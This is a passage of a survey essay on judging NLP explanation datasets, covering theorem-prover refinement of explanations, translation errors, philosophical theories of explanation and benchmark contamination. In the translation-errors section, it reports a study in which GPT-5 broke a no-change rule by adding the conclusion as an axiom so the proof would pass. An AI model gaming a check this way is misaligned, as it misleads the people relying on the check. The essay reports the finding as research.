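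Later systems have improved modestly on the first task. Wizwand's leaderboard *Entailment Tree Generation on EntailmentBank Task 1 (No Distractors)* lists *SEER* (2024), a system trained by reinforcement learning, at 40.6%. A version of Dalvi and colleagues' model the same size as *SEER* scored 34.4%.

General-purpose language models given only instructions and examples have done poorly at the task. In a preliminary experiment in *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs* (2024), they had an F1 of about 0.5 for the evidence but 0.25 for the proof. *From Sentences to Proof Trees* (2026) compared many prompting methods against models trained to write the trees, and a trained model did best. A model trained on gold trees also learns how the annotators liked to arrange their steps, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to validity.

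### Repairing explanations with a theorem prover

Formalizing explanations by hand takes trained experts a long time. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) automates the work with Explanation-Refiner, which pairs a language model with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs.

1. **Translate.** The language model turns each fact into an axiom, and turns the premise and conclusion into a theorem to prove. Isabelle reports syntax errors, such as missing brackets, and the model corrects them.
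2. **Attempt a proof.** The model sketches an argument in words, notes which facts it needs and writes the argument as formal steps. Isabelle checks each step.
3. **Return the failed step.** If the proof fails, the model receives the first step that failed, the error message and the facts involved.
4. **Revise.** The model rewrites the facts or adds new ones, while the system drops those the proof doesn't need. The process then starts again, up to ten times.

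In a simple e-SNLI example, the premise is that a woman is playing a violin, the conclusion is that she is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. The translation treats the playing as an event $e$, with the woman $x$ as its agent and the violin $y$ as the thing she acts on. The explanation becomes:

$$\forall y\,(\text{Violin}(y) \rightarrow \text{Instrument}(y))$$

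Isabelle can then replace "violin" with "instrument" in the description of the event, which proves the conclusion.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, gives a second example. The premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park. This would satisfy most readers, but the proof fails at the step to "people" and "outside" because the axioms don't include the facts that men and women are people or that someone at a park is outdoors. The model can use the failed step to identify what kind of fact to add.

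The 2025 system, Faithful-Refiner, first has the model analyze the grammar of each sentence. It also checks the translation for contradictions and overly general claims, and derives further implications from the facts to guide the proof. The table compares both systems with the 2021 manual audit. The systems' rows show the percentage of explanations that passed at once and the percentage that passed after revision.

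| | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid in the 2021 audit | 63% | 25% | 39% |
| 2024 system with GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| 2024 system with DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| 2025 system with DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

With GPT-4o as the model, the 2025 system's final result on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17% when feedback was limited to whether the proof had succeeded.

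The first row is a reason to interpret the improvements cautiously. Experts judged 39% of WorldTree explanations valid, yet only 2% to 7% passed the prover at the first attempt. The experiments used similar sampling methods, so most of this difference probably comes from bad translations and failed proof attempts, not the explanations themselves. The 2024 paper has more direct evidence. Llama 2 produced valid explanations for 7% of the e-SNLI items when it did everything itself and for 65% when GPT-4 did the translation. The rise from 2% to 37% on WorldTree therefore combines better explanations with better translations.

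Quan and colleagues also had people check the revised explanations from the 2024 system. They found no factual errors in the e-SNLI or WorldTree explanations, and errors in about 2% of the QASC ones. These errors were mostly overgeneralizations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false for snakes. A few explanations, mainly in WorldTree, had become valid by repeating the premise or the conclusion.

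Other projects have since extended the method. *PEIRCE* (2025) is a general toolkit for proposing, criticizing and revising explanations. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a language model's written reasoning into formal logic and, when a step doesn't follow, searches the context for premises that would support it. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) reuses Quan and colleagues' procedure for reasoning about people's intentions. Its prover sometimes gave different results for the same input, so the system takes a majority vote over several runs.

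### Translation errors

A theorem prover checks only the formulas it receives, so a successful proof shows little about the original sentences if the formulas mean something else. Translation errors can make a valid explanation fail or an invalid one pass.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, measured the first kind. They split EntailmentBank's trees into single steps, translated each sentence separately into first-order logic and used a prover to check whether the conclusion followed. With GPT-4o as the translator, it followed in only 2.9% of the steps. With a small model they trained for the purpose, the figure was 7.4%.

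One cause of failure is that separate translations name the same thing differently. If one formula contains "ReflectiveObject(x)" and another "Reflective(x)", the prover treats them as unrelated. When Lee and colleagues generated up to 16 translations of every sentence and accepted any combination that worked, the trained model's rate rose to 32.8%. Some of the remaining failures must come from EntailmentBank's looser standard, since a step that people find convincing may have no strict proof under any accurate translation.

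The second kind of error is harder to notice. If the translation turns a fact about some animals into one about all animals, a proof may succeed because of the mistake. If the axioms contradict each other, the prover can derive any conclusion. Faithful-Refiner tests for contradictions by trying to prove a statement that is always false.

In the 2025 study, people counted quantifier errors, such as "all" in place of "some", in a sample of DeepSeek-V3's WorldTree translations from every round of revision. They found errors in 38% of the translations made without the check for overgeneral claims and 31% of those made with it. The share of explanations that passed the prover was almost the same, at 70% without the check and 73% with it, so the pass rate hardly reflected the drop in errors.

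More capable models still make such errors. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 logic problems written in English. When a model wrote the translation and proof together, it usually reported failure if it could not find a proof. In another version, the model had to translate first and then prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 broke this rule in 107 of 909 runs by adding axioms, and in 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages can reveal added axioms, but not errors in the translation, where most of DeepSeek-R1's occurred.

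Two studies found related problems in formal translations of mathematics. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts checked translations of students' proof steps and found that 2% of the correct steps and almost 19% of the incorrect ones had changed in meaning. Often the translator had corrected a student's small mistake to make the formula acceptable to the prover. A tool for checking explanations could hide errors in the same way. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviewed 145 translations that had passed a proof checker but been rejected as unfaithful, and confirmed real errors in 132 of them.

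### Unstated premises

People normally leave out what they expect their audience to know. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes enthymemes as common in natural language. A gold explanation might therefore be invalid only because it leaves out a premise, as in the park example, and not because anything it states is wrong.

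The 2021 audit supports this for some datasets more than others. A plausible extra premise would repair 63% of the invalid explanations in WorldTree and 47% of those in e-SNLI, but only 29% of those in QASC. Valentino and colleagues suggest that QASC's limit of two facts was too tight for many of its questions. If so, those explanations are also too brief, but because of the format, and no single obvious premise can fix them.

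Even in WorldTree, brevity does not fully excuse the missing steps. Its annotators tried to include enough detail for a young child, and the bean explanation states that a bean plant is a plant, so its annotator was not skipping obvious facts to save the reader's time. The annotator may not have noticed the gap between a change in the environment and the environment itself. The word "environment" appears in both the question and fact 3, so a graph of shared words would show them as connected.

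Being able to repair an argument also proves very little, because, as *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out, any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". One of its examples is a tweet arguing that a vaccine is not a "classic vaccine" because someone who received it caught the disease. The missing premise is that a classic vaccine would have prevented this, which is what a critic would dispute. A repair should count in an explanation's favor only if the new premise is plausible in its own right and, preferably, useful for other arguments. The premise about changes in the environment passes this test.

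To make unstated premises explicit, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses a language model to write one to three intermediate statements between a premise and a claim. A program then translates them into logic to check whether the claim follows.

Another option is to replace strict validity with a standard that allows small gaps. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) rated arguments by whether their premises were relevant, acceptable and sufficient to make the conclusion reasonable. An argument could pass with minor information missing if the gap would not bother an ordinary reader.

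They applied this to about 1,000 arguments that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written for science and HotpotQA questions. Only 27% were sufficient. One argument concluded that the actor Frank Vincent had appeared in mob films by the director Ralph De Vito. Its premises were that Vincent had appeared in several mob films and that De Vito had directed several, but it had no premise that these were the same films. Brevity doesn't excuse this omission, because the missing premise is the main thing the argument needed to establish.

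Weir and colleagues' annotators agreed on 79% of the arguments before discussing their differences, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets that asked more loosely whether the reasoning was correct. The annotators were four of the paper's authors and had worked out more than 30 detailed conditions together, so other people might agree less often. Still, the result suggests that people can judge incomplete arguments fairly consistently if the instructions specify which gaps are acceptable.

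The usual scores don't reflect this distinction. If a model returned the six gold facts about bean plants and added the missing premise, its explanation would be valid, given the charitable reading of fact 3. But because the added premise is not in the gold set, precision would fall to 6/7 and F1 to 0.92, whereas a model that returned only the incomplete gold explanation would score 1 on both.

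## Whether gold explanations explain

A valid argument can show that something is true without showing why. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s what an explanation needs beyond good evidence, and several of their answers can serve as tests of a gold explanation.

### Reasons to believe and reasons why

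*Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (Hempel, 1965) distinguishes two uses of the word "why". Someone who asks why planets move in ellipses accepts that they do and wants to know what accounts for it. Hempel calls this an explanation-seeking question. But if a doctor says that a patient must have died of a heart attack and a relative asks why, the relative probably wants to hear the evidence. He calls this a reason-seeking question, and suggests it would be clearer to ask what reasons there are for believing the claim.

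According to Hempel, a good explanation of an event also gives a reason to believe that it happened, because anyone who had known the explanatory facts beforehand could have expected it. But a reason to believe something doesn't always explain it. A long series of measurements may convince people that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature without explaining why.

A student who asks "Why is the answer C?" may want proof that the answer key is right or may want to understand the science. A set of facts that meets one of these needs may not meet the other.

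### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel illustrated his own account with an observation the philosopher John Dewey made while washing dishes. Dewey took some glass tumblers out of hot suds and put them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while, and then shrank back inside. Dewey explained that the tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and pushed out the soap film. When the glass cooled, the air contracted.

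In the deductive-nomological model (from *nomos*, the Greek word for law), an explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises are particular facts, $C_1$ to $C_k$, and general laws, $L_1$ to $L_r$, and its conclusion is a sentence $E$ describing what happened:

$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r}{E}$$

In the tumbler example, the particular facts include the temperature of the suds and the film of soapy water on the plate. The laws include those that describe how gases expand and how heat passes between objects.

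Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), reprinted in shortened form as *The Logic of Explanation*, set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true.

The condition about laws excludes some valid arguments. "The bubbles expanded and then receded, so the bubbles expanded" is valid, but Hempel points out that it doesn't explain why they expanded. Some general statements also fail to explain what follows from them. If every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald, then Harry Smith, a member, is bald, but his membership doesn't explain why. Joining the board would not make a man lose his hair, whereas heating a gas at constant pressure would make it expand.

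We can therefore test a gold explanation by removing its general facts and checking whether the answer still follows from the particular ones. If it does, the argument is not an explanation in Hempel's sense, however convincing it is.

### The flagpole and the birth control pills

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* presents later theories largely as attempts to amend, extend or replace Hempel's model. Two counterexamples did much to prompt these attempts.

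In one of these, as van Fraassen's *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980) tells it, a flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. The Sun must then be about 53.1° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so anyone who knows this angle can calculate the shadow from the pole, or the pole from the shadow:

$$\text{shadow} = \frac{100}{\tan 53.1^\circ} \approx 75 \qquad\qquad \text{height} = 75 \times \tan 53.1^\circ \approx 100$$

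Both calculations fit Hempel's model equally well. But while the pole's height explains the length of the shadow, the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 100 feet high. At most, van Fraassen writes, it explains how someone came to know the height.

Hempel had discussed a similar case. A pendulum 100 centimeters long takes about two seconds to complete a swing, and a single formula links the length $l$ to the period $t$, with $g$ for the acceleration of free fall:

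$$t = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}$$

People readily say that a pendulum's length explains its period, but not the reverse, perhaps because we can change the length at will and the period changes with it. Hempel replied that we can also change the period at will, by changing the length, and concluded that common sense offers no clear grounds for preferring one direction. His reply is weak because changing the period this way still requires changing the length first.

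Hempel had a better answer for symptoms. Small white spots inside the cheeks are an early sign of measles, so a doctor can use them to predict a fever, but they don't explain it. Hempel suggested that the link between the spots and the disease might not be a true law, since injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the rest of the disease. He couldn't give the same reply about the flagpole, because the geometry has no exceptions.

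The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. John Jones regularly took his wife's birth control pills last year, and no man who takes those pills becomes pregnant, so Jones did not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills do not explain why he did not become pregnant.

Both examples are a problem for anyone who checks explanations with a theorem prover. A prover would accept both the argument from the pole to the shadow and the argument from the shadow to the pole. In the argument about Jones, dropping premises that the proof doesn't need would not remove the pills. The law is about men who take the pills, so the proof needs the fact that Jones took them.

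### Salmon's causal account

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, argued that explanations have a direction because causes do. Causes come before their effects, while people can infer either from the other. One can calculate how much air somebody blew into an air mattress from its pressure, temperature and volume, but the present pressure doesn't explain why they blew in that amount. Readers can work out many details of a car accident from a newspaper report, but the report isn't the reason the accident happened.

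Salmon also thought a reliable regularity may explain very little. Sailors knew long before Newton that the tides follow the Moon. In Salmon's view, they were right to think they didn't understand the tides, because they didn't know that gravity linked the two.

To explain an event, on this account, is to show how causal processes and interactions led to it. One of Salmon's examples is leukemia among military personnel who had watched an American atomic bomb test at close range in 1957. The explosion released radiation, the radiation traveled to their bodies, and there it altered cells in a way that made leukemia more likely. Fewer than one in a hundred developed the disease, so nobody could have deduced that a particular person would get it. Salmon still counts the exposure as explanatory, because it made the disease much more probable than it is for people in general:

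$$P(\text{leukemia} \mid \text{exposed}) > P(\text{leukemia})$$

Valentino and Freitas apply the same kind of comparison to the pills. The probability that a man becomes pregnant is the same whether he takes them or not, so they are not part of the explanation. This comparison is not enough to identify an explanation, because a falling barometer also makes a storm more probable. Weather conditions cause both, and no causal process leads from one to the other. Salmon therefore requires a causal connection as well as a change in probability.

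Applied to a gold explanation, the test is whether any of its facts describes something that helped to bring about what the answer describes.

Van Fraassen objected that many scientific explanations don't trace a process of this kind. Some use laws about which states are possible at a single moment, such as Boyle's law for gases or the exclusion principle in quantum mechanics. He considered Salmon's type of explanation very important but only one among several. Salmon thought the gas laws had little or no explanatory power until the theory of molecules supplied the causes behind them.

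### Contrastive explanation

Even a real cause can be the wrong one to mention. Van Fraassen points out that "because he was hungry" is a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" if the person asking wonders why Adam didn't give it back to Eve, but a poor one if they wonder why he didn't eat some other fruit. Van Fraassen calls the alternatives that the person asking has in mind the contrast class.

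His medical example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small percentage of them. Suppose a mother asks why one of her sons has it. "Because he had untreated syphilis" explains why he got it and his brothers did not. But if all the members of his club had untreated syphilis, the same reply doesn't explain why he got paresis and they did not.

Valentino and Freitas, citing the philosopher Peter Lipton among others, conclude that the causes worth mentioning are those that make the difference between what happened and the alternative implied by the question. Which causes to mention also depends on who is asking. Van Fraassen quotes an example in which a physician attributes a road death to bleeding, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner.

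Van Fraassen discusses one attempt, by Bengt Hansson, to make this precise. An answer $A$ is a good explanation of why $E$ is the case, in contrast to the alternatives $x_1$ to $x_n$, if it makes $E$ more probable than they are on average:

$$P(E \mid A) > \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid A)$$

Van Fraassen notes that by this measure the shadow would again explain the flagpole, because it makes a height of 100 feet far more probable than any other. A contrastive test is therefore best used with a causal one. Van Fraassen thought that the direction of an explanation depends on context and should sometimes reverse. For example, a landowner might choose the pole's height so that its shadow would reach a certain stone. But the landowner's plan came before the pole, so this explanation still runs from cause to effect.

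For a multiple-choice question, nobody has to guess the contrast class, because the alternatives are printed below the question.

### The singer's former band

For the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, the supporting facts show that Andrew Wood, the former lead singer of Malfunkshun, was the member who died just before *Apple* came out.

As in the argument about the bubbles, these particular facts are enough to reach the answer without a general law. They also don't give a cause, such as why Wood ended up in Malfunkshun or why that band broke up. They do better on the contrastive test, since the date of Wood's death explains why the question is about his earlier band and not another member's.

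The crowd workers are not at fault for leaving out causes, because the question is about which band it was, and a history of Malfunkshun would have been irrelevant. The word "explanation" suggests a comparison with science that these questions were not designed to support.

### Two sticks

WorldTree's example of a force producing heat is two sticks getting warm when someone rubs them together. The gold explanation has five facts, which Valentino and Freitas list:

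1. A stick is an object.
2. Rubbing things together means moving them against each other.
3. Friction is a kind of force.
4. Friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other.
5. Friction causes an object's temperature to increase.

This explanation does well on every test. Facts 4 and 5 are general, and the conclusion depends on them. They name a cause that comes before its effect, since being warm doesn't make the sticks rub together. The explanation also passes the contrastive test easily if the alternative is two sticks lying side by side, which would stay cool.

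The explanation is still thin. Valentino and Freitas distinguish explanations that cite causes from those that describe the underlying mechanism. A reader learns from the five facts that friction warms the sticks, but not how. A fuller account would include the fact that rubbing makes the molecules at the surface move faster.

The explanation also needs more than a cause. In Valentino and Freitas's version, the statement to be explained is that the warming of the sticks "is an example of a force producing heat." Facts 4 and 5 explain why the sticks get warm, but explaining why this is an *example of a force* producing heat also requires fact 3, which only classifies friction.

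### The petrified palm trees

The correct answer to the question about petrified palm trees near glaciers is that their presence "most likely provides evidence" that the area once had a tropical climate. Xie and colleagues print all seven gold facts. Two of them provide most of the support for this answer: palm trees usually live in tropical areas, and fossils of a plant show that it used to live where people find them. The other five are definitions and classifications, such as that petrified plants are fossils and that "tropical" is a kind of climate.

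The argument uses the fossils to infer the warm climate, but the climate helped cause the fossils by allowing palm trees to grow there, some of which later turned to stone. The fossils are to the climate as the shadow is to the flagpole. Salmon mentions fossils, along with tree rings and diaries, as records that help people infer the past.

The same facts would make a reasonable explanation if they were turned around to explain why there are petrified palm trees near glaciers. Hempel calls explanations like this self-evidencing, because the event to be explained is also the main evidence for the facts that explain it. For example, dark lines in the light from a star may be the only evidence that its atmosphere contains hydrogen, and the hydrogen explains the lines. He argues that this explanation isn't circular as long as nobody uses it to prove that the lines exist.

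WorldTree's annotators recorded only the evidence that the area was once tropical. To explain why it was tropical, they would have needed facts about, for example, a warmer period in Earth's history or how continents move. They had no reason to add any, because the exam question was reason-seeking in Hempel's sense, meaning that it asked for grounds for believing a claim.

### The light bulb

For the WorldTree question about what generates waves that can cross a vacuum, the gold explanation includes the facts that a light bulb generates visible light, that light is a kind of wave and that light can travel through a vacuum.

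The answer follows from classifying light bulbs as sources of light, since whatever is true of light in general is true of the light they produce. These facts are all general and the deduction uses them, so the explanation comes close to meeting Hempel's conditions. It does less well by Salmon's standard. The fact that light can cross a vacuum is a regularity, like the sailors' knowledge of the tides, and the explanation leaves out the fact that light, unlike sound, needs no material to carry it.

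Whether this counts as an explanation depends on what puzzles the reader. It helps a student who doesn't know what kind of wave a light bulb produces, but not one who wonders how anything can travel through empty space, because one of the premises simply states that this happens.

These examples were chosen to differ, so they don't show how common each type is. Other gold explanations in WorldTree, such as the one about sulfur dioxide and acid rain, do give causes.

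There is some larger-scale evidence about unnecessary facts, the problem in the pills example. Science teachers who rated WorldTree's gold facts for Jansen and colleagues classed 14% as extra detail, meaning the explanation would have no important gap without them. This measures irrelevance in Salmon's sense only roughly, because the teachers judged what an explanation of the answer should include, not what made a difference to the outcome.

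### Why the other options are wrong

The other options in the palm tree question are that the area once had more water, that it was once grassland, and that it has active faults. None of the seven gold facts is about water, grass or faults.

The facts still favor the right answer in Hansson's sense. Suppose that, given the gold facts, the probabilities are 0.9 for a tropical climate, 0.6 for more water, 0.2 for grassland and 0.1 for active faults. These numbers are invented, and they sum to more than 1 because several options could be true together. The correct option passes because its probability is well above the average of 0.45. But a student who chose "more water" might object that palm trees need water too, and nothing in the gold explanation answers that objection.

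There is a more serious gap in the gold explanation for the question about which trait of bean plants isn't affected by a change in the environment. It relies on seed type being inherited, but this doesn't explain why seed type is a better answer than plant height, which is also partly inherited. Poor soil or too little light can stunt a bean plant without changing its seed type, but the explanation has no fact about how the environment affects height, leaf color or bean production, the three wrong options.

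Such gaps are fairly common. The 2021 audit by Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas found them in about a quarter of its WorldTree sample.

If a question has exactly one correct answer, a proof that it is C also proves that A, B and D are wrong, but it doesn't explain to the student what is wrong with them. Annotators could reply that their task was to explain the correct answer, and that covering the other three options would make each explanation much longer.

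### Explanations from a biology textbook

For comparison, Valentino and Freitas examined the Biology Why Corpus, which pairs 193 why-questions with passages from an undergraduate textbook that answer them. They sorted the contents of a sample of explanations into 11 kinds of knowledge. They give the sample size as 50, but their percentages fit a total of 51. The table shows how many explanations contained some of these kinds of knowledge.

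| Kind of knowledge | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Processes and mechanisms | 75% |
| Definitions | 73% |
| Attributes and properties | 73% |
| Causal interactions | 71% |
| Functions and roles | 71% |
| Analogies and comparisons | 53% |
| Classification, or parts and wholes | 43% |
| Probabilities and statistical relevance | 8% |

One passage explains why a blood transfusion should not mix blood types. Some bacteria that normally live in the body carry molecules very similar to those that mark type B blood. A person with type A blood makes antibodies against these bacteria, and the same antibodies react with type B blood. The passage describes a mechanism step by step, unlike the five facts about the sticks.

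Only 17% of WorldTree explanations use a fact from the table of causes, far below the figure for the biology corpus, but this gap is not a fair measure of the difference. Valentino and Freitas read the biology passages and judged what kinds of knowledge they contained, while the WorldTree figure depends on which table an annotator put each fact in. The biology corpus also consists entirely of why-questions, and its readers are university students.

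A causal sentence in a passage doesn't show that the passage gives the relevant cause, either. One question is why inbreeding does not directly cause evolution. Valentino and Freitas's example of a causal interaction is the statement that inbreeding and genetic drift can both cause a loss of genetic variation. This describes an effect of inbreeding but doesn't explain why evolution isn't a direct effect too. The textbook passages probably explain more than WorldTree does, but the percentages overstate how often they explain the answer.

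The high figure for definitions is less doubtful, because textbook authors, who did not have to link sentences by shared words, still used definitions in nearly three quarters of the explanations.

### The case for the gold explanations

Some philosophers don't accept the assumption behind the criticism so far, that a good explanation of an event names a cause. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe four patterns of explanation that the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished: deductive; probabilistic; functional, which describes what something contributes to a goal; and genetic, which traces how a later state developed from an earlier one. Some WorldTree questions, such as how being green helps a grass snake, call for a functional explanation. The gold fact that prey use camouflage to hide from predators is a good answer, although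 it doesn't describe how snakes became green.

Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, leave open whether some why-questions have non-causal explanations. If some do, a better theory of causation would be only part of a theory of explanation. Valentino and Freitas seem to have moved in this direction when they softened their claim that an explanation must cite causes in *On the Nature of Explanation*. The weaker wording is easier to defend in the case of the light bulb.

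A stronger defense is that the critics are wrong about what gold explanations should explain. Jansen and colleagues describe an explanation as a set of facts that together show why an answer is correct, and Wiegreffe and Marasović's survey found that datasets of human explanations generally address why an input has its label. That is a fair thing to explain, and a gold explanation can do more than give evidence for the answer. An answer key gives a student excellent reason to believe that C is correct without showing what makes it correct. The facts about palm trees show what makes it correct, because the exam asked what the fossils are evidence for, and they are evidence for a tropical climate because palm trees usually grow in the tropics and plants leave fossils where they lived.

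The same defense works for the answer "Malfunkshun." A music historian's word would be a reason to believe that answer, but the answer is right because Wood was the member who died and he had sung for Malfunkshun.

This defense succeeds, but it limits the explanations to why certain words answer a certain question. Explaining the answer about the sticks still requires most of the physics a student would need to explain why they get warm. The answer about the palm trees can be explained without saying why the climate was tropical, so a system could reproduce all seven gold facts without any information about the causes of climate.

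Definitions can belong in an explanation because some readers need them. Mattioli and colleagues cite work by Hoffman and others, who hold that what counts as an explanation depends on the learner's needs, goals and previous knowledge. WorldTree's annotators wrote for readers who know very little. A child who doesn't know that petrified plants are fossils can't apply a rule about fossils to petrified palm trees, so that child needs the definition even though it names no cause. The textbook authors evidently thought that university students needed definitions too. But a definition can't replace the principle it helps the reader apply.

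Valentino and Freitas conclude that researchers should not evaluate explanations by entailment alone, because deduction doesn't separate explanation from prediction. They recommend also testing for unification, Kitcher's idea that good explanations cover many phenomena with few patterns. Researchers could also label each gold explanation by what it gives the reader, such as a cause, a function, a classification or evidence, and report scores separately for each. WorldTree's tables of causes, changes and if/then rules are a start, but they don't record the direction of explanation. "If a plant left fossils in a place, it used to live there" has the same form as "if heat is added to a substance, the substance absorbs it," although the first goes from effect to cause and the second from cause to effect.

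## Answers from memory and from search in language models

The HotpotQA team designed their benchmark for models that had to find each answer in the supplied Wikipedia paragraphs. Large language models' training data includes Wikipedia, so they may be able to answer a question without the paragraphs. WorldTree's exam questions, which are also part of the ARC benchmark of school science, come without any text, so a system has to answer them from memory or from facts it retrieves.

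### Scores with and without the text

In a closed-book test, a model receives only the question. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a closed-book test on HotpotQA for a model that normally answered from retrieved passages. With its usual instructions, the model got nothing right, apparently because it declined to answer. When it had to give its best guess, it got 67% right, more than three quarters of the 86% it got right with the passages.

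Small models answer far fewer questions correctly from memory than larger ones. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, gave the exact gold answer to only 18.3% of HotpotQA questions without retrieved text. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

Memory may also explain why deleting evidence had so little effect on newer models. The three 2026 models that Tao and colleagues tested still answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions correctly without the evidence for one hop. That is close to the 67% another model scored when given no text, although the two tests used different questions and scoring.

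In 2020, giving BERT three retrieved facts raised its accuracy on WorldTree's questions by about ten percentage points. A model that already knew such facts could legitimately answer from memory, because the questions come from exams, which are supposed to test what a student remembers. A student who knows that molecules slow down as a substance cools, for example, has learned what the question about freezing water is meant to test. Memory is a problem only if the model remembers the exam question itself.

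### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the test questions or their answers. HotpotQA's development questions have been online with their answers for years, and anyone can download WorldTree's. A model can also answer from memory without contamination. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia's bonobo article, but never on the question about the reserve, may still answer that question without reading the paragraphs.

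The simplest way to filter out questions that models can answer from memory is to ask them closed-book and discard those the models get right. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long texts, gave 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the texts, and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly. The models were told to abstain if they weren't confident, so this filter probably missed some questions whose answers they knew. Such an instruction can hide many correct answers, as with the HotpotQA model that went from 0% to 67% when it had to guess.

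Removing known answers doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Other tests check for traces of the test items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes three such tests on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Researchers searched the web for the wording of the questions, reworded them to see whether accuracy fell, and asked models to guess hidden parts of an item, such as an answer option. Rewording lowered average accuracy in law and ethics by 20 percentage points. The guessing test flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions, averaged over six models, and most often those in science and mathematics.

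That is a bad sign for WorldTree, which has the same kind of questions. But a model can easily fail the guessing test without having memorized anything. The options in a science question often follow a pattern, so a model given "solid" and "liquid" can guess that the hidden option is "gas". Rewording can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it.

Changing the facts avoids these difficulties, because no model can have learned an invented answer in training. For 73 of their rebuilt MuSiQue questions, Tao and colleagues measured the effects of the invented names and the competing chains separately. With the original questions, deleting one hop's evidence turned an average of 23.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. This rose to 57.9% with invented names and rewritten evidence, and to 91.3% when competing chains were added. The invented names and rewritten evidence barely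 changed accuracy on the full text, which went from 94.9% to 93.0%. The models could evidently read the evidence well enough, but with the original names they often didn't need it. The rewriting also split some facts into several statements, so memory may not explain all of the rise from 23.3% to 57.9%.

A benchmark can also ask about events that happened after a model was trained. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions for models that search the web, each depending on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. It uses obscure events, such as small earthquakes and minor sports matches, because models might learn about famous ones in later rounds of training. Every model tested scored below 2% closed-book. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of hard search questions, although people needed about as much effort for both. Such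 questions become outdated, since a model trained a year later may have learned the answers.

### Finding the bridge entity without writing it down

A model may answer a two-hop question it has never encountered by combining two facts it has learned. Researchers call this latent reasoning if the model writes no intermediate steps. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" this way, the model would have to retrieve Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, internally and then retrieve his mother. It could also complete the sentence using a learned direct association between the song and the mother's name.

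In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for signs of the two hops inside three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote templates for 52 types of question and generated 45,595 prompts from Wikidata.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer $l$ produces a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}^l$, for every word or part of a word. For the first hop, they took this list at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses at its last layer to choose the next word. The result shows how strongly the layer favors the first part of Stevie Wonder's name:

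$$\text{recall}^{\,l} = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}^l)\,W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

They compared this score with the score for a prompt about a song by someone else, such as "Thriller". If the song made no difference, the "Superstition" prompt would score higher half the time. At the best layer, the original prompt scored higher in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest.

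For the second hop, they changed $\mathbf{x}^l$ slightly in the direction that increases recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, where chance would again give 50%. Larger models were therefore better at the first hop but no better at the second.

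The smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This is weak evidence for a connected process, because both hops would succeed about 45% of the time if they succeeded independently at rates of 71% and 64%. The evidence is stronger for particular types of question. For up to 12 of the 52 types, both hops succeeded on more than 64% of prompts. These rates don't measure accuracy, because the second test compares predictions with each other and doesn't require a correct answer.

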